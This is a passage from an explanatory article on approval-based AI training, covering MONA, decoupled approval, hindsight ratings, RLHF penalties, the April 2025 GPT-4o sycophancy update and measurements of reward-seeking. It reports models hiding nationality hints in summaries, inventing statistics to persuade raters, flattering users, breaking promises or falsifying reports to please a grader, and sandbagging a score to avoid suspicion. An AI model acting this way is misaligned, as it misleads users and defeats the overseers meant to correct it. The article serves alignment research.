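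Another safety researcher doubted that work on MONA would change what AI companies do. He argued that if planning over long horizons caused visible problems, companies would switch to shorter ones on their own, and if the problems were invisible, companies would need strong evidence before paying for a remedy. Shah answered with a case in between. A coding agent trained by ordinary RL might learn to leave out error checks because this makes its programs faster. When bugs appeared months later, everyone would blame the difficulty of anticipating everything, and nobody would suspect the training method. Yet a company that tried MONA would find fewer bugs in the agent's code.

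Shah also said in 2025 that a company could use MONA in production almost immediately, since it had been about as hard to run as ordinary RL. But he expected a first attempt to go badly unless people had already practised giving approval that lets a model perform well. He considered how to give such approval by far the biggest open question, and said he knew of nobody who had tried to answer it. By then the core team had moved on to other work. Heath has since tried replacing the calculated approval with learned approval, but only in the gridworld and with very little training.

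## What happens when the overseer looks at results

MONA's protection depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. Farquhar and colleagues require that nobody base approval on what the action actually led to. They also tested a version that breaks the spirit of this rule in the loan task, where a model summarizes a loan application and then decides on the application using only that summary.

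In this version, a frozen model (one that training leaves unchanged) read each summary and made the loan decision. The score of that decision became the approval for the summary. Training was still myopic, because the summary received no credit for anything the trained model did later.

The hacking came back quickly. The trained model learned to convey the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summaries, and that tone influenced the frozen model's decisions. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the decisions changed too.

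Two summaries from the model trained by ordinary RL show how subtle such hints can be. The applications were identical except that one teacher was Welsh and the other English. Both earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The Welsh woman's summary cited her "very low debt-to-income ratio", while the English woman's included a warning that her thin margin "needs careful consideration". In this data set the correct decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones.

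Suppose the frozen model accepts an applicant with probability f after reading the summary (the values of f here are invented). A correct decision scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1, so the summary's expected approval is 2f − 1 for a Welsh applicant and 1 − 2f for an English one. If a neutral summary gives f = 0.6 in both cases, the approvals are 0.2 and −0.2, which average zero. If a warm summary raises f to 0.9 for the Welsh applicant and a cool one lowers it to 0.1 for the English applicant, both summaries score 0.8. The hack still takes two steps, but the training algorithm treats them as one because the frozen model's decision is now part of the summary's immediate rating. The model can therefore learn the hack with γ = 0.

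Freezing the second model does prevent the trained model from developing a private code with its own later step, because the model reading its output never changes. The trained model can only use signals that the frozen model already responds to, such as tone.

Giving the result only a small weight in the rating doesn't avoid the problem either. In the complaints example, the manager's objection to the forged receipt could still outweigh its payoff. But an overseer who sees nothing wrong with a summary's tone would rate the warm and cool versions equally on his own judgement. Any weight on the result is then enough in principle to favor the hints, though a very small weight might have no effect because training is noisy.

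Results that depend on further decisions are dangerous for the overseer to look at, but some results are harmless. Shah would let an overseer see the page that a click opens, and the theorem on control incentives already allows for the state that an action directly produces.

### Six ways to arrive at a rating

Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to construct approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety. Outcome dependence generally increases down the list.

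| How the overseer arrives at the rating | What the agent gains by influencing |
|---|---|
| He predicts how he would finish the task himself after this action | His opinion of whether the action would help him |
| He predicts how useful the action is if the agent carries on, without watching it do so | His expectations of what the agent will do |
| He asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The forecast, which may include hacks he hasn't noticed |
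| He finishes the task himself, in an accurate simulator or in reality, and uses the score | His own later actions |
| He lets the agent finish the task in a simulator and judges the consequences | Anything the simulator reproduces |
| He lets the agent finish the task in reality and repeats the calculations of ordinary RL | Everything that follows |

If the overseer predicts how he would finish the task himself, the agent gains nothing from plans that only it could complete. This is safe but very restrictive. A manager who can't program would see no use in the first line of a good program, since he couldn't write the second. Judging a plan is usually easier than carrying it out, so the researchers expect that predicting how useful the agent's action will be is often the right choice. Their main experiments used this kind of approval, which requires the overseer to guess how the agent will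 continue, as he does with Ngo's novelist.

The loan task shows why it matters whether the overseer predicts his own decision or makes it. If he only predicts it, he expects to compare income with expenses, so a warm summary and a cool one with the same figures look about equally useful. The tone might still affect his opinion, but nothing rewards the model for matching it to the applicant's nationality. If he makes the decision and the score becomes the approval, the model is rewarded whenever the tone nudges him towards the answer that the biased data count as correct. He would never knowingly consider nationality, but the tone can lead him to do so without realizing it. In the experiment, the frozen model took the overseer's role.

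If the agent finishes the task in a simulator, its incentives are much like those of ordinary RL. The one benefit is that it can't learn to exploit anything the simulator leaves out. For example, an agent trained in a simulated office without a payment system can't learn to misuse one. The researchers note that a designer might as well use ordinary RL inside the simulator. Semi-myopia, in which the overseer rates each step after seeing the whole task, also belongs near this end of the list. It also leaves questions of decision theory to the agent, according to Oesterheld's result.

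### Better forecasts of the wrong thing

A prediction market lets people bet on a result, and the price gives a forecast. Suppose the overseer opens a market on each loan decision's score. Some traders notice that the summaries contain hints about nationality. They expect a high score and bid the price up, but they have no reason to tell the overseer why. He sees the high forecast and gives the decision a high approval rating, so he rewards a hack he hasn't noticed.

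Less able forecasters would have protected him. A summary without hints leads to an average score of at most 0.4, while a summary with perfect hints can lead to a score of 1. If the forecasters spot the hints in a fraction q of cases and otherwise expect 0.4, the average forecast for summaries with hints is

0.4 + 0.6q.

The better the forecasters are at spotting hints, the more the model gains by including them.

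The DeepMind researchers were not entirely consistent about prediction markets. Their blog post and one part of the paper list a prediction market among the acceptable sources of approval. Elsewhere the paper uses the loan market as a warning that an overseer who delegates has to worry about whether the predictor shares his aims. Three months after publication, the researchers said more firmly that the overseer shouldn't forecast the future with a highly accurate simulator or market and then rate the outcome. A market can satisfy the rule against observing consequences because the price comes before the decision, but a perfect forecast of a result gives the agent the same incentives as the result itself.

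The overseer could instead ask how well an honest lender would decide from the summary. This is a better question, but settling bets requires a result, and the only one recorded is the score that rewards hints. He would have to pay people for their opinions and judge those opinions himself.

Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about the limiting case, in which the overseer's foresight is perfect. Let V*(s) be the highest total reward that any policy can expect from state s onwards. An overseer with *ideal foresight* sets the approval to the value of the state s′ that the action leads to:

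A(s, a) = E[V*(s′)].

Without discounting, the MONA agent then maximizes

R(s, a) + A(s, a) = R(s, a) + E[V*(s′)] = Q*(s, a).

An agent that takes the action with the highest Q* in every state follows an optimal policy. MONA with ideal foresight therefore earns as much reward as ordinary RL at its best, even though it trains on one step at a time. The researchers present this as proof that myopic training needn't make an agent less capable, provided the approval is good enough.

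However, the theorem is about the *recorded* reward. If that reward is flawed, ideal foresight leads MONA to the best available hack. In the loan task, V* is 1 after a summary that fully conveys nationality and at most 0.4 after one that conveys nothing about it, so an overseer with ideal foresight would approve of the hints.

The approval in the camera task was accurate in a different sense. The researchers calculated it from a corrected reward function, which gave 1 point for the first box and subtracted 1 for each further box. The theorem implies that MONA would have learned to block the camera if they had used the recorded reward instead. Its good behavior in that task depended on the researchers writing down what they wanted, which an overseer of a more complicated task may be unable to do.

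### Approval learned from examples

Farquhar and colleagues left it to others to find out which of the six constructions works best in a realistic setting. Heath began this work in March 2026 by rebuilding the camera task with several kinds of approval, including noisy, deliberately wrong and learned versions.

For the learned version, Heath trained two simple classifiers on individual moves from sampled episodes. One estimated the probability that a move belonged to intended behavior, and the other estimated the probability that it belonged to cheating. The approval was the first probability minus the second. In the best run, Heath also calibrated the estimates by adjusting them to match how often each behavior occurred.

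| Training | Cheated | Did the intended task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from the original researchers' released data. Heath trained only the agent in the last row, for 1,536 steps, with approval learned from 512 examples. If each step is one move, that is about 30 full-length episodes. None of the new runs exceeded 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most settings had a single run.

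The zero in the last row is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that seldom gets one box into the hole has little chance to cheat by pushing in two. Heath attributes the poor performance mainly to too little training, and accepts that longer training might produce either a competent agent or a cheating one.

This overseer also had an advantage because its cheating classifier learned from examples that somebody had to label, whereas MONA is meant for hacks that nobody can recognize. Heath didn't test approval based on either the overseer or the agent finishing the task, so the frozen-model experiment remains the more direct evidence about outcome dependence.

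### Rating one action and taking another

An agent can also gain by tampering with the rating after the overseer has given it. Decoupled approval, the method Uesato and colleagues used for their apple-collecting agents, addresses this by having the agent draw two actions independently, carry out one, and ask for a rating of the other.

The researchers compare decoupled approval with a safer but impractical procedure. Before every action, the agent describes what it proposes to do, and a person rates the proposal. The agent acts only after the rating is given, so any tampering comes too late to affect that action's rating. This would require a person to be available at every step. Decoupled approval also prevents an action from affecting its own rating, but it lets the person give the rating later.

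Suppose an honest action deserves a rating of 0.7 and tampering deserves 0.1, but tampering adds 1 to whatever rating the system records next. An agent rated on the action it takes receives 0.7 for honesty and 1.1 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. Under decoupling, let p be the probability that the executed action is tampering. The average recorded ratings are then

honest: 0.7 + p

tampering: 0.1 + p.

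Honesty leads by 0.6 whatever p is. In the policy-gradient version, each update is proportional to the recorded rating multiplied by ∇ log π(k | s), the direction that makes the rated action k more likely. The inflation c depends only on the executed action, so its average contribution is

E[c] × E[∇ log π(k | s)] = 0.

The second factor is zero because the action probabilities always add up to 1, so the updates that would make each action more likely cancel out when averaged over the policy.

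The cancellation fails if an action raises only its own rating. Uesato and colleagues call such actions *self-aggrandizing*. If tampering adds 1 to ratings of tampering and nothing to ratings of honesty, honesty averages 0.7 and tampering averages 0.1 + p, where p is the probability of tampering. Tampering then has the higher average once p exceeds 0.6. If an agent starts out tampering 5% of the time, tampering averages only 0.15, so the agent learns to do it less. The researchers suspect that decoupling can still work when self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough, but they haven't proved it.

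The implementation also affects how often the agent tampers. The Q-learning version needs a correction for how often the agent asks about each action. Without this correction, the agent tampered in 19% of episodes instead of 12%.

Decoupling also makes ordinary hindsight difficult, because the overseer often has to rate an action that nobody took. He must imagine its effects, which the researchers acknowledge can make approval harder to give. A frozen model could instead simulate what would have followed, and Farquhar and colleagues describe their loan experiment as conceptually related to decoupled approval. But decoupling wouldn't have prevented the hack in that experiment, because the advantage comes from the rated action itself. A slanted summary raises its own score when the frozen model reads it, even if the trained model never submits that summary.

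### When seeing results makes an assistant more honest

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *RLHS* that an assistant gives more truthful advice when evaluators see the likely results before they rate it. This seems to contradict the loan experiment.

One argument for showing the overseer results is that ratings given earlier depend on the overseer's foresight. A customer who rates a shopping assistant at the end of a conversation is predicting how the purchase will turn out. The assistant has just supplied much of the information behind that prediction, so it can earn a better rating by making him too optimistic. The proposed remedy is to simulate the purchase and its result, then show the result to the evaluator before asking for a rating.

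The simulated result must not depend on the assistant's claims. For example, if a language model predicts whether a television has the promised resolution, the designer can leave the conversation out of the model's prompt. The prediction may still be wrong, but the assistant can't make it more favorable by lying.

In the main task, a customer has one requirement, such as 8K resolution, and a choice of three products. The assistant can see a table of their features and the customer can't. The researchers scored each purchase as follows:

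- buying nothing: 0
- buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement: −1
- buying one that does: the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

A customer who pays $1,500 when a suitable television was available for $1,200 therefore scores 0.8.

A large language model played the customers and rated the conversations. When the model rated them immediately, a small Llama 2 assistant learned to please customers while harming them, with an average score of −0.71. When the model rated them only after seeing whether the purchase met the customer's requirement, the average was 0.18. In one example, no television on sale had 8K resolution. The assistant trained on immediate ratings claimed that two did, while the one trained with hindsight told the customer that none did.

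The simulator didn't have to be very good. When the researchers used the assistant's own small model to simulate the results, the average score was still 0.12.

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of a Llama 3 assistant on 200 people. Participants rated the conversation on a scale from 1 to 5, once before learning whether their purchase met the requirement and once afterwards. Those who had bought something could then keep or return it, which gave a measure of regret.

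| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two assistants about equally until they found out what they had bought. This is good evidence that immediate approval can reward misleading advice and that hindsight can reduce the problem. However, a language model supplied the training ratings, and the participants chose from questions with prepared answers, so the study doesn't show how well hindsight works when people supply the ratings.

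### Which results to show

Farquhar and colleagues reply that the two experiments concern different kinds of reward hacking. Claiming that a television has 8K resolution is a single-step hack, because one false answer is enough to get the high rating. Myopic training does not prevent this, but hindsight can, because the overseer can tell from the result that the claim was false. The hints in the loan summaries increase reward only through a later decision, so an overseer who rewards the result of that decision rewards the hints too.

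The experiments otherwise have much the same structure. In both, a model that doesn't change reads what the trained model has written and makes a choice, and the result of that choice affects the rating. The simulated customer has to read the conversation to decide what to buy, so the shopping assistant can steer him just as the loan model steered the frozen lender. Steering the customer towards a high score means helping him find a suitable television at a good price, whereas steering the lender towards one means passing on information that the lender isn't supposed to use.

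The theory in *RLHS* makes the same assumption about the score. With N steps of hindsight, the estimated difference in value between two policies is wrong by at most

γᴺ⁺¹(r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ),

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards for one step. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 9 with no hindsight, about 3.1 with 10 steps and about 0.05 with 50. Seeing further ahead therefore brings the evaluation closer to the truth, provided that the rewards measure what the person really wants. In the camera task they didn't, and the agent cheated more as the number of later rewards it learned from increased.

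Even a correct simulation can stop too early. If it covers only the day of the purchase, a cheap television that fails in its second year gets an excellent score. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer, multi-stage processes will need more adaptive simulations. Extending the simulation would reveal the television's failure, but it would also include more later decisions that an agent could influence.

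The DeepMind researchers think it is safer for future superhuman systems to keep approval based on foresight and to handle single-step hacks in other ways, such as giving the overseer better help. The case for hindsight is stronger for a shopping assistant, because a customer can easily check whether a television has the right resolution and a catastrophe is unlikely.

A designer might also use the two methods for different parts of the rating. The overseer could check an assistant's factual claims against the product table, which no later decision can change, and judge how useful its advice will be without seeing what the customer does next. This would expose the lie about 8K resolution without rewarding the assistant for steering the purchase. Neither team tested this combination.

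## Chatbots trained on human ratings

The shopping assistant, trained on immediate ratings of single replies, learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't. Companies train chatbots on much the same kind of feedback, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). These chatbots are the closest thing to approval-directed agents in wide use.

The model first learns by imitation, predicting text that people have written and usually copying examples of good replies. People then rate or compare the model's own replies. Next, the developer trains a second model, the *reward model*, to imitate these judgments, and uses RL to adjust the chatbot until the reward model scores it highly (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*). The reward model stands in for Hugh, who couldn't read every reply the chatbot tries during training.

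Unlike Christiano's Arthur, the finished chatbot doesn't have to estimate a rating before it answers. The ratings have shaped how it tends to answer, whether or not it also thinks about them.

MONA and RLHF are similar when people rate one reply at a time. A chatbot's whole reply is one step under Farquhar and colleagues' definition, so training on single replies is myopic. The difference is that MONA relies on raters to consider an action's later consequences, while a person comparing two chatbot replies may consider only which one reads better.

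### Imitation and approval in one formula

Developers commonly add a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Let x be the user's message, y the reply, r(x, y) the reward model's score and π₀ the imitation-trained model. RL then looks for the policy π that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π₀),

where KL is the divergence from the block-stacking example and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy has a simple form:

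π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve the formula for r and put the result into the objective, which becomes β ln Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*) for each message. The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is never above zero and reaches zero only when π = π*.

The chatbot starts from the imitator's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with approval. When β is very large, it stays an imitator. As β approaches zero, it gives the highest-rated reply every time, provided the imitator had some chance of giving that reply.

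Suppose an imperfect imitator of the clerk gives a small probability to two replies he never sent. The reward model scores an apology at 0.7, ignoring the customer at 0.3 and a discount at 0.9. It scores a forged receipt at 0.95 because the receipt looks real.

| Reply | Imitator | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apologize | 79% | 84.4% | 90.6% | 0.2% |
| Ignore the message | 20% | 14.3% | 0.4% | about 0% |
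| Offer a discount | 0.9% | 1.2% | 7.6% | 42.4% |
| Send a forged receipt | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.4% | 57.4% |

A moderate penalty works well here. At β = 0.1, the chatbot almost never ignores customers and rarely forges anything. With a weaker penalty, it exploits the reward model's mistake, and forgery becomes more common than the discount once β falls below about 0.023. No single value of β separates forgery from the discount, because the penalty only measures how unusual a reply is, and both are unusual.

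### Why the penalty can fail

If the imitator had given forgery a probability of exactly zero, no setting of β could have raised that probability. Cohen and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a learned imitator can't be relied on to assign such zeros. In unfamiliar situations it doesn't know enough to rule out every action its demonstrator would never take, and RL can make any of those it fails to rule out more likely.

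Part of the trouble is that the penalty measures the chatbot's divergence from the imitator rather than from the clerk. Suppose the imitator copies the clerk exactly, except that it forges a receipt once in a thousand cases, which the clerk never does. Imitation training makes KL(clerk‖imitator) small, and here it is only 0.001 nats. A chatbot that behaved just like this imitator would have an infinite divergence from the clerk but zero divergence from the imitator, so it would receive no penalty for forging receipts.

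Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result about an idealized imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about the demonstrator and gives shorter programs more weight. Each hypothesis has a slightly longer variant in which the demonstrator behaves the same way until some unprecedented event, then does whatever earns the most reward. No data from before the event can distinguish the two. If the extra instructions take Δ bits, these variants keep at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. An RL agent can therefore wait for the event and switch to nearly optimal reward-seeking while diverging from the imitator by at most Δ bits. If Δ were 20, for example, the limit would be about 14 nats over the agent's whole lifetime.

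More demonstrations hardly help. They include some simple events that hadn't happened before, but the complexity of the simplest event that still hasn't happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous data sets. They acknowledge that nobody could build the idealized imitator, and take the theorem as a warning about increasingly careful and open-minded learners.

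The researchers also looked for the effect in a real language model, Mixtral. One copy played a teacher and learned by RL, while an unchanged copy played the student. The teacher's reward was the positive sentiment of each student reply, which another model scored from 0 to 1. The researchers capped the teacher's divergence from the original Mixtral at 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation, instead of penalizing it.

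With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing back, which counted as neutral and earned 0.5. The teacher used much of its 20 nats on the first few silences. After that, the original model would have predicted silence anyway, so continuing used almost none. With 10 nats, the teacher managed this only some of the time.

| Comparison, judged by GPT-3.5 | Preferred the less optimized teacher |
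|---|---|
| Original model against 10-nat teacher | 84.7% |
| Original model against 20-nat teacher | 88.7% |
| 10-nat teacher against 20-nat teacher | 82.3% |

A limit of 10 nats still allows behavior that the original model would show in one of about 22,000 (e¹⁰) conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. If they are right, the trained teacher's behavior was further from that of real people than from that of the model that imitated them.

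The experiment supports the claim that RL can steer an imitator into simple, inhuman behavior with only a small penalty. It is weaker evidence about approval, since no person rated anything and the teacher learned from the total reward for the conversation. A chatbot trained on single replies can't make up for an early penalty in later turns, but it can do so within a long reply by switching near the start to a style that raters like.

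Cohen and colleagues propose measuring the agent's divergence from the cautious imitator described earlier. If the imitator's set of credible models includes the true demonstrator, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. Divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as divergence from the demonstrator, so limiting the first also limits the second. The agent would sometimes have to stop and ask for help. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for large language models.

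### More convincing, but no more correct

The penalty matters because the ratings can be wrong. Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes a model better at its task or only better at persuading people that it is.

The researchers used two models with 7 billion parameters each, small by the standards of 2026. One answered questions about long passages by picking one of two answers and arguing for it. The other wrote programs for difficult coding problems. For the question-answering model, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's assessments of similar arguments and one on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots.

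The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for the coding task. Evaluators in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests available. This reward correlated with human judgments at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between two people's judgments.

After training, 35 people with experience of reading and question-answering judged the answers, and 10 students with programming experience judged the programs. They had 3 minutes per answer and 10 per program, and earned more for judging correctly. They didn't know which version of the model had produced each one.

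| Task and reward | Change in approval, percentage points | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. Evaluators did worse than chance after the model was trained with the task's own reward model.

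The evaluators put as much effort into checking the trained model's work as the untrained model's. They used the full three minutes on answers from both, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained model's arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more believable. In one answer about academic publishing, it made up precise economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. Its programs were harder to read, so evaluators tended to write a few tests, all of which wrong programs often passed. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full test suite, while the untrained model's attempt passed 58.3% but failed the evaluator's first test.

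When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the deceptions, not RL itself. The deceptions were all single-step hacks, which myopic training doesn't prevent.

A rater with more time or better help would have caught some of the errors. But these raters were allowed more time than most people spend rating a chatbot. Wen and colleagues point out that developers often rely on anonymous users who spend perhaps a minute on a comparison, and that developers who spot-check the results can be misled too.

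### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a milder problem with ChatGPT, which a very large number of people used. On April 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

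OpenAI traced part of the problem to user ratings. The update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company said the signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but admitted that the changes had weakened its primary reward signal. The programmer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's early assessment that changes to feedback, memory and the freshness of the data had each looked beneficial alone, but may together have tipped the model into sycophancy.

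Approval also influenced the decision to release the update. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that some testers found the model slightly "off", but users preferred the new version in comparison trials, and OpenAI released it. The trials weren't an independent check on the training, because the training had partly aimed to please the same users.

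This is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, because OpenAI changed several things at once. But it shows that the problem can get through a large developer's tests.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Delayed ratings can expose bad advice, as they did for the shopping assistant. But a user's satisfaction after a month depends on a long series of replies. If training rewarded each reply based on that satisfaction, a chatbot could gain reward by gradually making the user dependent on it. A developer could avoid this by using the long-term measure to identify unreliable raters or rating instructions, not to reward individual replies.

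### Do models come to pursue the rating?

The models in Wen and colleagues' study may not have known that anyone was rating them. Training could have strengthened whatever habits happened to persuade people. A more capable model might instead work out what its grader wants and act on that.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking, which they define as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behavior. When the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeker and a well-intentioned model behave the same way. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore gave models false beliefs that would lead the two to behave differently.

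They trained two copies of a model on thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader prefers some feature f and that another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. If R is how often f then appears in the model's work, the measure is

R(grader wants f, leadership doesn't) − R(leadership wants f, grader doesn't).

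A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. In early trials, giving the model a belief about only the grader didn't work, because the model inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four checkpoints (saved versions) from the RL run that produced OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. Most of the features were coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favor grew during the run, while the gaps between other pairs of parties changed less. The growth was clear on some tasks but uncertain on others.

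Another test put honesty in conflict with completing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but it could complete the task only by breaking that promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded completion multiplied the model's odds of breaking a promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by 68 at the late one. At the late checkpoint, the effect was similarly large on a task where the model could falsify a regulatory report.

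None of this tests training on human ratings. Højmark and colleagues attribute the effect to *outcome-based* RL, in which automated graders score the results of a task, for example by running unit tests. They also measured two models that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. The average gap in the grader's favor was 86 percentage points in the gpt-oss-120b model, compared with 33 in the ordinary version, and 15 in the Kimi K2.5 model, compared with 2. The models they built to validate the method learned from selected examples, not from rewards. They limit their claims to the kinds of tasks they tested, and speculate that a chatbot trained on human feedback might be most sensitive to what earns reward in conversation.

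The finding may not hold for all outcome-based training either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL on checkable tasks, and didn't find the effect. This was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it weakens the case that such training automatically produces reward-seeking.

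Differences in training diversity might be one reason results vary. *Physics of RL*, a post that uses a mathematical toy model, proposes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 tasks. If they come in 10 types, a habit that works on only one type can be reinforced about 100 times. With 100 types, that falls to about 10. Working out what the grader wants is useful on all 1,000 tasks in either case, so variety favors it even if the model rarely does so at first.

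In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues developed a more general framework that describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and they checked it across several RL pipelines and models. It likewise predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favors strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. This prediction concerns the variety of the training, not whether people or unit tests supply the reward, so it gives no special reason to blame human ratings for reward-seeking.

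Variety alone also doesn't favor reward-seeking over an honest wish to do what the user wants, because that wish is just as general. The reward-seeker gains an advantage only where the grader makes mistakes. Wen and colleagues found many such mistakes in human ratings, but unit tests make many too.

### Predicting approval and causing it

An approval-directed agent would score highly on Højmark and colleagues' test because it is supposed to change its behavior when its beliefs about the overseer's ratings change. The late o3 checkpoint's fault was following an automated grader against the wishes of the people the grader was meant to serve.

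A more serious difference is between predicting approval and trying to cause it. Let H(a) be the rating Hugh would give action a if he judged it now, and let r be the rating that is eventually recorded. An agent that predicts approval maximizes E[H(a)]. An agent that tries to cause approval maximizes E[r | do(a)], which includes every effect the action has on Hugh or the record.

Suppose the complaints assistant can either offer the customer a discount, which the manager would rate 0.9, or edit the ratings file to show a 1. He would rate the editing 0. The predictor offers the discount, and the reward-seeker edits the file. If the manager is on holiday and nobody will ever rate the reply, the predictor still offers the discount because he would have approved of it, while the reward-seeker has nothing to gain. Højmark and colleagues expect a reward-seeker to be least reliable when oversight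 is absent or has lost its influence.

Some of the behavior that Højmark and colleagues report fits either description. Checkpoints of o3 sometimes searched for the grading script and read it, which would help an agent predict its score without changing how the script works. An episode from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos looks more like managing the grader's impression. A model that had obtained the correct answers without permission deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

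Training on ratings doesn't reliably select a model that only predicts ratings. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, training selects a pattern of thought to the extent that the pattern leads to behavior that gets it selected. If some replies in training can raise the recorded rating by changing the rater or the record, an agent that looks for such replies gets higher ratings than one that only predicts. If no reply can do this, both get the same ratings, and the outcome depends on which way of thinking the model was more likely to have in the first place.

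A developer therefore can't tell from good ratings which kind of agent the training has produced. Højmark and colleagues' method could help, since they note that it also works for dispositions other than reward-seeking. One copy of a chatbot could learn from synthetic documents that people check a certain kind of reply, while another copy learns that nobody ever checks it. A predictor would reply the same way in both cases.
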